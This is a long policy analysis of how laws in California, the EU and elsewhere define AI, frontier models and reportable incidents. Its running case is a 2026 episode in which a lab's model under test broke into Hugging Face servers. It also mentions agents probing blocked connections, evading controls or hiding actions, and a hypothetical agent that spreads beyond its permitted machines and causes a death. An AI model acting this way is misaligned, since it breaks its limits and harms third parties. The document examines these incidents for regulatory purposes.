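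GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, would go further than OpenAI and require developers to report near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious near misses. But it is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. A coding agent might try a blocked internet connection hundreds of times a day, usually to download harmless software. If developers had to report every attempt, officials would have to search a very large number of reports for the important ones. A workable rule would need a further condition, such as that the agent got past a control or hid what it had done.

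Hoefer reports that, without waiting for a statute, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents during training.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. He told Mission Local that it had "multiple state pathways" that could have applied. SB 1047 probably would have required a report, because it defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if the harm had not happened. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that its mandatory audits could have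 helped, but an annual audit could easily miss a fault in one test environment.

Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, ordered a review of the state's AI rules on 18 September. The order revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations, several of which would change what the law covers:

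- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- Independent testing would apply throughout training and development as well as deployment.
- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.
- The state could cap *recursive self-improvement*, which the summary describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.
- The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

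Wider incident reporting addresses the gap that the break-in exposed. Testing during training would address a different problem by letting a company find a dangerous ability before it ran a test like OpenAI's. The most surprising phrase is "all AI companies," which, read literally, would abandon SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and cover a two-person firm that sells a translation app. But the same summary refers to oversight of "powerful" models, so the eventual bill may well keep some threshold.

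Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). SB 53's regular review could not be relied on to fix the problem, because the definition that left out the break-in is not one that must be reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the definitions that the Department of Technology must reconsider by 1 January 2027 and every year after that: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

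### The EU's research exemption

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI. It is less clear that the AI Act required it to. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but the act, like SB 53, defines these mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, normally within five days, so it can cover an attack on another company's servers even if it causes no deaths.

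A developer could argue that the act did not apply at all, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Legislators had a good reason for excluding this work, since researchers would otherwise need legal paperwork for every experiment. The exclusion matters a great deal for the Hugging Face case because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

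Andrš argues that unreleased models may still fall under the act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The act and the Commission's guidelines offer several grounds for that view, of uneven strength:

- *One model was already public.* An exclusion for work before release is hard to apply to a model that customers in the EU can already use.
- *The two models may be related.* If the research model came from the same main training run as a product on sale, the Commission could count it as a version of that product.
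- *Internal use can still serve customers.* A recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that writes code or training data for the next commercial model might fail this test.
- *The test reached the real world.* The act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But it uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it badly.

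The exemption therefore seems unlikely to cover the public model, but the research model is a less clear case. If OpenAI trained it separately, used it only for experiments and never meant to sell it, the company has a serious argument that the act does not apply. That would be odd, because a developer's duties would then be lightest for the models it considers too experimental or too dangerous to release.

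The European Commission may soon have to take a position on whether the act applies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Even if the act does apply, the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share its lessons with one another, as GovAI notes.

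### California sues without a reportable incident

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without a critical safety incident. His office opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November. Bonta argues that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

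Foreseeability is a familiar test in American negligence law, and courts can apply it to a language model as easily as to a dam or a guard dog. An argument based on foreseeability does not depend on how many operations the developer used, whether it had released the model, or whether more than 50 people were hurt. Calo had expected unpredictable robots to make this test harder to apply. Bonta argues that a company that tests models for hacking ability, with their safety restrictions reduced, should expect them to hack.

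SB 53 may offer a second way to hold a developer responsible without a reportable incident. A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use. If a company promised in its framework to isolate its tests and then didn't, the attorney general could argue that it broke the law even though nobody was hurt. How useful this is depends on how specific the company's promises were.

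A subpoena can also cover questions that a voluntary inquiry left out. OpenAI let outside researchers study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May, according to Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Bonta can demand records on both subjects. However, general law could not give the state early notice. His office investigated after OpenAI had told the public, and a company that kept a similar incident quiet might never face the same questions.

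### Four events under seven definitions

Other harms produce quite different gaps. The table below compares the Hugging Face break-in with three imaginary events:

- *A hiring rule.* A retailer in Colorado ranks job applicants with a points system that a manager wrote by hand. It deducts 20 points for each year out of work, so parents returning from long leave rarely get an interview.
- *A small distilled model.* A company with six employees uses 4 × 10^24 operations to distil a language model from a larger one, and publishes the parameters free of charge. Somebody builds an agent on it. The agent spreads to computers it was never meant to use and disables a clinic's equipment, and a patient dies.
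- *A delivery robot.* A robot with a learned navigation system knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a hip.

The distilled model is the most realistic of these. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

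Each row uses one text to represent its position, and "in" means only that the definition covers the technology or company involved.

| Object defined | Break-in | Hiring rule | Distilled model | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (European Parliament, 2017) | Out | Out | Out | In |
| AI system (EU AI Act) | In, unless the research exemption applies | Out; people wrote every rule | In, as part of the agent | In |
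| Use in decisions about people (Colorado, 2026) | Out | In, if the score materially influences the decision | Out | Out |
| Public service (China's generative AI measures, 2023) | Out; an internal test | Out | Only if somebody offers it to the public in mainland China | Out |
| General-purpose model (EU AI Act) | Public model in; research model disputed | Out | In | Out |
| Compute (above 10^26 operations) | Probably in | Out | Out | Out |
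| Developer (Carnegie clause, $1 billion in research spending) | In | Out | Out | Out, unless the maker also spends that much on general AI |

Even when a law covers a company, regulators often get no report of an incident. SB 53 covered OpenAI, but the company had no clear duty to tell California about the break-in. If the loss of control had killed someone, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the company had discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have had 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

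Once Colorado's law takes effect in January 2027, the retailer will have to tell rejected applicants, within 30 days of the decision, what part the points system played. It will not have to send the state an incident report. Applicants may learn about the deduction from the explanation, but only the retailer's records would show how many parents the deduction had kept out.

Parliament's 2017 plan would have given the delivery robot a registration number and a "black box" recording, but it never became law. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the robot's provider would have to report the broken hip to a national authority if the robot counted as high-risk, for example because its navigation software was a safety component of a regulated machine. Otherwise, the pedestrian would rely mainly on product liability law, which has never depended on a definition of AI.

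The distilled model is almost the reverse of the break-in. SB 53 lists death from loss of control as a harm, but the model is too small, so nobody has to report the death in California. The law encourages reports about smaller models, but only from frontier developers. In the EU, the model probably counts as general-purpose because it generates text and took more than 10^23 operations to train. But it took fewer than 10^25, so its developer would have to report the death as a model provider only if the Commission had already designated the model as a systemic risk.

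Lowering the compute threshold far enough would require the six employees to report incidents, but they might not know of any, because they cannot see what people do with copies of a model that anyone can download. The clinic would know about the damage first, and a security researcher might later work out which model caused it. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting on open models and agents, which fits this case better than a duty on the developer. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, but under the current definition a death caused by this model would not be a critical safety incident, whoever reported it.

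## Why the definitions changed

Every definition lawmakers have chosen since 2014 covered some harms and missed others. Four explanations for their choices are plausible, and each should have left a different pattern in the dated drafts:

- *Learning.* If lawmakers learned from new technology, definitions should change soon after a new kind of system appears.
- *Lobbying.* If companies shaped the scope, texts should change after companies ask, and in the direction they asked for.
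- *Copying.* If drafters reused available wording, the same phrases should turn up in laws with different aims, including phrases that fit badly.
- *Communities.* If different groups brought different harms to lawmakers, the object should depend on which group got a hearing, even when the technology is the same.

More than one of these can be true, so the most useful evidence is a change that fits one explanation and not the others.

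### Learning from new technology

General-purpose AI is the obvious place to look for evidence that lawmakers changed the definitions because of what they had learned. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that versatile models had made the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which classified systems by their intended purpose, out of date. The order of events only partly supports this argument.

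The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose systems "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes obtained for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). The Council added them to the draft act anyway in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues date the term's use in the act to 2023, about two years too late. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so governments may have been learning from language models that few voters had heard of.

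Slovenia's draft of the EU's AI Act exempted the original developers of general-purpose systems, but France's draft six months later gave them most of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Language models improved in those months, but France had also replaced Slovenia as chair of the Council, so better models may not explain the change. When governments discussed the French plan in May 2022, some welcomed it and others insisted that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation".

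When ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, drafts already included duties for developers, but no such duties were yet law. Members of Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since that summer, so the release seems to have made an existing dispute urgent rather than started it. Parliament adopted its article on foundation models in June 2023, and by that October negotiators were discussing a separate top tier for the most capable models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the vagueness of the act's provisions to the late arrival of general-purpose AI as a concept. The concept was two years old when negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, but the top tier had been under public discussion for only about two months.

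The OECD's November 2023 revision is the clearest example of learning from new technology, because the OECD cited ChatGPT as a reason for dropping "human-defined objectives" from its definition.

The main problem with this explanation is that the definitions and the technology sometimes changed independently. The EU restricted fully automated decisions in a 1995 directive, long before modern machine learning. The European Parliament concentrated on robots in 2017, although lenders had used scoring software for decades. Colorado's senators replaced "AI systems" with "automated decision-making technology" in May 2026, four days after a federal court stopped enforcement of the old act.

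### What companies asked for

Freedom of information requests have produced good evidence of what companies wanted from the EU. Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the documents it published deserve more weight than its conclusions. The table also draws on the group's later report, *Byte by byte* (2023), and on documents described in Perrigo's Time article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

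| Request | Text that followed |
|---|---|
| Google, July 2022: general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves, and could hardly meet the high-risk rules | Council, December 2022: developers keep duties, which the Commission will adapt later |
| Microsoft, autumn 2022: no separate section on general-purpose AI | Council, December 2022: section kept |
| US government, September 2022: the definition of AI is over-inclusive | Council, December 2022: narrower definition |
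| OpenAI, September 2022: drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their output could pass for human work | Parliament, June 2023: amendment gone, but new duties for foundation models |
| OpenAI, September 2022: do not treat drafting job descriptions or exam questions as high-risk | Exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions |
| Microsoft, September 2023: exempt foundation models that are not on the market | Final act: duties depend mainly on placing the model on the EU market |
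| Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023: no disclosure of copyrighted training material | Final act: developers publish a summary of training content |
| Google, October 2023: reject the top tier for the most capable models | Final act: extra duties for models with systemic risk |

Companies got only some of what they wanted, and even those successes don't prove influence, because legislators can reach the same view independently. The narrower definition of AI is one example. The US government complained in September 2022, but Slovenia had circulated a narrower text ten months earlier, after governments such as Ireland's had objected to the broad one. Critics cited by Schyns say Google had favoured a narrow definition for longer, and it may have persuaded some of those governments. Schyns concedes that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked.

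The AI Act has a limit similar to the one Microsoft requested for models that are not on the market, and because of it lawyers now dispute whether the Act covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. But EU product law had applied such a limit for decades, so the drafters could have arrived at it without Microsoft's help.

Companies had more access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament reported more meetings on AI in March 2023 than in any other month that year. That month, Parliament's two lead members proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. By June they had dropped this proposal in favour of duties for foundation models.

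The timing is consistent with both lobbying and ordinary politics, because conservative members thought the March proposal would classify many harmless activities as high-risk. OpenAI told Time that it supported the new category of foundation models, so Parliament's text was a partial victory for the company, though it also imposed duties.

Companies disagreed with each other about what the rules should cover. In October 2023 Microsoft asked for rules covering only the most capable models, and within days Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for those models. A year earlier, a software lobby founded by Microsoft had circulated a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because smaller firms would be left with the cost of compliance.

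The most effective corporate pressure in the EU probably came through governments, which had votes in the Council, unlike companies such as Google. France had hopes for Mistral, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source developers like it. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and campaigned against the rules. On 10 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy deadlocked the talks by refusing tighter regulation of foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Spain's compromise followed eighteen days later. The final act lightened the duties for ordinary models further, though the three governments did not get the voluntary system they had asked for.

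The California legislature's records link SB 53's revenue test to worries about startups, and its harm requirement for some incident reports to opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied. The California evidence is better than the evidence from a similar sequence of events in Brussels, because California legislators recorded why they made the changes.

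Lobbying best explains the details of a definition: which developers are exempt, whether the duty falls on the developer or the customer, and how bad an incident must be before anyone has to report it. There is much less evidence that companies determined the kind of thing a law regulates, such as uses or models. Most of the large AI companies would have preferred the EU to regulate only uses, but it regulated models as well.

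Companies may influence regulation through their expertise. Officials who know less than the companies have to ask them for information, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that this invites regulatory capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society 2.3 times as many. So businesses were not overwhelming officials with research, at least in public comments. But the study covers only submitted comments, and a company that can meet officials has less need to cite research in writing.

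### Borrowed wording

In their handbook, published by Aspen Digital, Adams and colleagues trace almost every legal definition of AI they examined to one of four sources: the US defence act of 2018, the OECD's 2019 text, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Interviews with legislative staff suggested that drafters often had little record of the assumptions behind the wording they reused.

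The OECD family of definitions derives from a textbook, Russell and Norvig's standard work on AI. Sun and colleagues trace it from there to the OECD, and then to international technical standards, US guidance and the AI Act. The textbook describes an intelligent agent that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors. Accordingly, a 2019 OECD expert report listed sensors, "operational logic" and actuators as the three main elements of an AI system.

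Credit-scoring software has no actuator, so on a strict reading it would not be an AI system unless the bank employee who turns down the loan counts as the actuator. The OECD's diagram allowed for this, since it said that sensors and actuators can be human. Someone who had started from credit scoring would not have described it that way, so the awkward result is good evidence that the definition was copied. The AI Act's phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" is also good evidence of copying, since the OECD had just dropped it as misleading.

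The EU and the OECD copied from each other. EU drafts used "content" and "infer" two years before the OECD did. The OECD said in its later memorandum that its update was meant to support alignment with definitions then under discussion in the EU and elsewhere.

Legislators also seem to copy numerical thresholds from earlier rules. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea changed the duties and conditions attached to the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's order, but kept the number even after developers had passed it. Legislators tracking the technology closely would have had reasons to raise or lower it.

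Copying explains why a definition lasts, but not why legislators write new ones. When Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, they could have copied the defence act's definition, which was eight months old. They wrote their own because they wanted to regulate decisions about consumers. Some copying is deliberate policy. Members of the European Parliament chose to match the OECD's definition, which spares companies from working with two definitions of the same thing.

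### Different groups and different harms

In 2024, Colorado passed an act on "consequential" decisions, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, on very large models. Both bills came after ChatGPT, both faced opposition from AI companies, and both took their general definition of AI from the OECD family of definitions. Technology, lobbying and copying therefore explain little of the difference in what they covered. The bills differed because they targeted different harms, discrimination in Colorado and catastrophe in California. Groups worried about catastrophic risk, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, had formally sponsored the Californian bill.

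Earlier cases fit the same pattern. RoboLaw's lawyers and engineers studied machines that could injure people and asked who would be liable. The sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act were responding to reports of discriminatory software. Unlike learning, this explanation also accounts for why new positions add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Civil-rights groups, for example, still cared about hiring software after safety researchers began to warn about biological weapons.

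A group can be active for years without much effect. In 2015, safety-minded researchers published an open letter, which more than 8,000 people signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The first US compute threshold came eight years later. The European Commission's 2018 expert group had 52 members from universities, civil society and industry, and commissioner Margrethe Vestager indicated that regulation would build on its work. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand and control. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that nobody took him seriously. Less than five years later, EU negotiators were drafting rules for models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood".

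The strongest objection to giving communities most of the credit is that the argument was already available in 2018, and the main change by 2023 was in the technology. Advocates seem to identify the harm a law should address and often what it should regulate, while a visible event like the release of ChatGPT determines when legislators listen. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 had a similar effect on proposals to cover internal testing.

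Safety researchers are also hard to separate from companies. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), described a close-knit community that had unusual influence on policy for its size and was organised around forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. But employees of leading AI companies helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which mentioned 10^26 operations before Biden's order adopted the figure. If the paper influenced the order, that would be evidence for both lobbying and expert communities as causes of the change.

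In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Those hearings did not lead to a federal definition of frontier models, so their witness lists are weak evidence about how definitions get written.

Meetings and drafts are more closely linked in the European Parliament. Schyns counted 1,012 reported meetings on AI by mid-January 2023. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of those with industry, while the Greens and the Left held nearly half of those with civil society. In their amendments, the Greens and the Left wanted any system with undetermined uses to count as high-risk, while the European People's Party and Renew wanted only limited duties for the original developers. However,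 most members did not have to report their meetings. Politicians also tend to meet people they already agree with, so the shared views may have come before the meetings.

China's choice of public-facing services followed mainly from the powers its internet regulator already had, so none of the four explanations fits it especially well. Something similar may have happened in the European Parliament, where the robot resolution came from the Legal Affairs Committee and dealt at length with civil liability. The office that drafts a law affects what it covers, so a different office may write a different definition even if technology and lobbying stay the same.

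## Should a statute fix the definition, and who may revise it?

Legislators have rewritten and borrowed definitions of AI for most of a decade, but several legal scholars think many laws would work better without one. A law against deceiving customers, for example, applies whether a false claim comes from a salesman or a chatbot. Others accept that some laws need a definition but don't want the legislature to write it into the statute, because amending a statute can take years.

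### The case against defining AI

In a 2016 article on regulating AI systems, Matthew Scherer explained why AI is hard to define. People recognise intelligence mainly in human beings, so definitions of AI tend to refer to human abilities, which are themselves hard to define. Definitions based on achieving goals only replace one difficult word with another. Scherer still defined AI, in terms he admitted were circular, as machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. This arguably includes a pocket calculator, since people need some thought to do long division. Schuett cites Scherer for the point that many legal definitions are imprecise. Scherer's argument therefore shows that a good definition is hard to write, but the law may still need one.

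In "You Might Be a Robot" (2019), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley suspected that no right definition of robots or AI exists, because the technologies vary so much and change so quickly. A definition can also cover people it wasn't meant to, as when a law on social media bots covers a person who posts with a phone's help. Casey and Lemley preferred to regulate behaviour. In traffic law, for example, they wanted "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" rather than rules on which cars are robots. If courts had to tell robots from other things, they wanted them to do so case by case. If the law needed a written definition, they preferred a short-lived one from a regulator to a lasting one from a legislature.

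In the driving example, a ban on running red lights needs no definition of AI, because running one is dangerous whoever or whatever is driving. Deciding whom to prosecute is harder without a definition. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act had to specify when a vehicle drives itself, because the immunity of the person in charge depends on it.

Schuett concludes more narrowly that legislators should use the term "AI" to set a law's scope only if they have a definition good enough for a law. The existing definitions are, in Schuett's view, too broad and too vague, and Schuett doubts that any definition could avoid both faults, because the term covers systems with very different risks. Schuett therefore recommends that legislators name the causes of the risk, whether a technique, an application or a capability. For instance, a virtual assistant may call for consumer protection if it can buy things,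 but not if it only reminds its owner of birthdays.

These alternatives do better on Schuett's tests but don't pass all of them. A law on reinforcement learning would cover harmless game-playing programs. A law on systems that can move physical objects would cover both vending machines and industrial robots, though their risks are very different. Schuett therefore recommends combining several features, and thought the EU's 2021 proposal did so. In that proposal, the term "AI" was an "empty shell", and the lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined the scope. Negotiators later removed the binding list of techniques, so the scope came to depend much more on the word "infers".

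Schuett also considered general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. The concept seemed too vague to define, so Schuett suggested naming a capability that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, or "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". In November, the Governor of California announced a proposed cap on models that design their own successors. Schuett's wording would be far too broad for that cap because it arguably covers a spam filter that retrains itself every night.

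Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, makes a more practical argument in "When Not to Define AI", the closing essay of the handbook by Adams and colleagues. AI can make discrimination, deception and unsafe products more widespread or harder to detect, but it rarely creates an entirely new kind of harm, so a law can often address the harm directly. Naming a technology can also favour the version that legislators know. Early US telecommunications law was designed around voice calls over dedicated circuits, and officials later struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. Early internet copyright law was designed around central platforms that could remove infringing files, so it suited them better than peer-to-peer networks.

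Garcia adds that the companion terms in AI laws, such as "deployer" or "consequential decision", may sometimes be enough by themselves. Garcia wants drafters to check first whether their aims depend on identifying AI, which the aims of a law on biased hiring probably don't, but does not oppose all definitions of AI.

### Knowing in advance

The main reply is that people must be able to find out beforehand whether a law applies to them. The EU's Court of Justice has held that individuals must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". A ban on discrimination can meet that standard without mentioning AI, since every employer knows it applies. But a duty to file a safety report every three months cannot apply to everyone, so the law has to identify who must file.

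This reply rules out a law that imposes such duties without saying what they apply to, but it does not show that they must apply to AI. A police force can tell whether it uses facial recognition, and a landlord can tell whether software scores its tenants. Schuett's approach is therefore not ruled out, while Casey and Lemley's preference for deciding case by case suits penalties after an accident much better than paperwork required beforehand.

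Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that legislators cannot write rules for a technology they cannot define. Weitzel collected one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would treat a cheap calculator as AI, and another third had no definition. Those figures include national strategies and international agreements, in which a bad definition does companies little harm. Weitzel also doubts that a single definition would help in every field, and proposes a way to decide when a definition should err on the broad or narrow side, which in practice is fairly close to Schuett's position.

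Enforcement seems to depend more on whether an inspector can tell from outside who is covered than on whether the statute names AI. Defenders of definitions might also argue that laws that don't name what they regulate tend to go unenforced, because no agency has a list of companies to inspect or a budget for inspecting them, but the evidence for this is thin. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention AI, yet it was the basis for the ruling against the credit agency SCHUFA. New York City defined hiring tools in detail and still enforced its law badly.

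### Scoring the definitions

Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, tried to measure whether definitions were fit for regulation. They set seven conditions for a definition:

- It names no technology that could become obsolete.
- It does not favour or harm particular sectors of the market.
- Its technical terms are unambiguous.
- It avoids subjective terms.
- It excludes work from fields outside computing.
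- It excludes computing that is not AI.
- It includes all AI techniques.

They also compiled examples of AI, of other computing, and of work from fields such as statistics and engineering, to help check what each definition covers. A definition poses a "critical risk" if it is not neutral between market sectors or if it covers either kind of non-AI work. A definition that breaks any other condition is rated "revision needed". The table shows how seven definitions did on the last three conditions, which account for nearly all the faults.

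| Definition | Covers work outside computing | Covers computing that is not AI | Misses some AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
| OECD, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Critical risk |
| European Commission proposal, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Inconsistent |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
| Algorithmic Accountability bill, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
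| UK bill, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Critical risk |
| Brazilian Senate bill, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Revision needed |

None of the seven definitions passed. The OECD's wording, for example, covers thermostats because they make decisions that influence their surroundings. The UK bill also broke the condition on subjective terms by referring to "cognitive abilities". Brazil's bill did best because it required machine learning, logic or knowledge representation, but it left out search methods and generative AI. The paper lists five definitions at critical risk in its conclusion but six in its discussion. The sixth is the EU proposal, which the summary table lists as needing revision.

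The method assumes that a good legal definition matches what computer scientists call AI, which is a questionable aim for a law. The Algorithmic Accountability bill scores lower for covering ordinary data processing, though its sponsors intended that. The scores also don't account for the conditions that trigger a law's duties, so a definition can be rated a "critical risk" of overregulation even in a law that imposes no duties on thermostats.

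As a remedy, Bezerra and colleagues propose a list of techniques that only AI uses. Such a list could easily go out of date, which the first condition is supposed to prevent. They would also exclude statistical methods that assume a particular model of how the data arose. Logistic regression is usually one of these, so their remedy would probably exclude many credit scores.

### Powers to revise

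A definition can become outdated even if it leaves out the word "AI". A rule based on 10^26 operations also needs updating, and somebody needs the power to do it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, amend the thresholds for systemic risk to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, as Maldonado points out. It does not let the Commission rewrite the definition of an AI system. The Commission amends the thresholds through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time. More than 30 models had exceeded 10^25 operations by mid-2025, but in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing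 the thresholds.

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have given officials similar powers. It would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue rules updating the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them, according to the summary in *SB 1047*. If the agency missed its first deadline, the definition in the statute would have stayed in force, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

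An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. California's expert group, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, had wanted thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated". The yearly report helps legislators notice when a threshold is out of date, but it doesn't simplify the process of changing one.

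The California Department of Technology must weigh five factors in its recommendations:

- Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. The department must align with a federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
- The views of academics, companies, open-source developers and governments.
- Whether developers can tell, before they train or release a model, that the law will cover them.
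- How complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests.
- Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three factors are reasons to prefer numbers to tests of what a model can do, since no developer knows its model's test results before training. None of the five concerns how dangerous the covered models are. SB 53 separately requires the department to consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier of AI development. Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December is strong evidence that the 10^26 threshold now misses some models at that frontier. The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June, before both that disclosure and the Hugging Face break-in, though it can still consider recent evidence on its own initiative.

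If the department's first report, due by 1 January 2027, recommends a lower threshold, legislators would still have to pass a bill. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A model that would need 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 might therefore need between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 by the time the new threshold applied.

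The yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) separately asked officials to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to that definition, including those that large developers had recently reported. This change would also need a bill.

### Federal agencies after Loper Bright

For forty years, US federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may consider the agency's view. Garcia concludes in the introduction to the handbook that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies and has to get them right in the statute.

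Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to give meaning to a particular term. If Congress regulated "advanced models" without defining them, and the Commerce Department decided that the term meant every model above 10^25 operations, a judge could reject that reading. If Congress instead told the department to set the threshold by regulation, a judge would mainly check whether the department had stayed within that power and acted reasonably. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would delegate in this way, but would only let officials raise the thresholds. *Loper Bright* concerned federal agencies, so it does not prevent California from giving a state agency this kind of power.

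Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector, and to create a process for updating it regularly. Congress would have to clearly give CAISI the legal power to make that definition binding. The definition could then spread to the states, because SB 53's first factor would push California's department towards any definition in a federal law or regulation.

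CAISI's definition would have the same timing problem as every capability test, and frequent updates would make it worse. A developer might plan a model in March under one set of tests and finish it in September under another. Companies could also argue for a narrower definition at every revision.

### Speed against certainty

In general, the faster officials can change a definition, the less a developer can rely on it. The table lists the arrangements roughly from slowest to fastest.

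| Arrangement | What a change takes | What a developer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A recommendation, then a new statute | The definition stays the same until legislators amend it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | An agency rule and the board's approval | Changes come through a yearly process |
| EU compute thresholds | A delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block | Usually a few months' warning |
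| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A decision by a Commerce Department official | 180 days' notice, and the numbers can only rise |
| Trump administration's reviews before release | Officials choose a model | Very little, since the criteria are secret |

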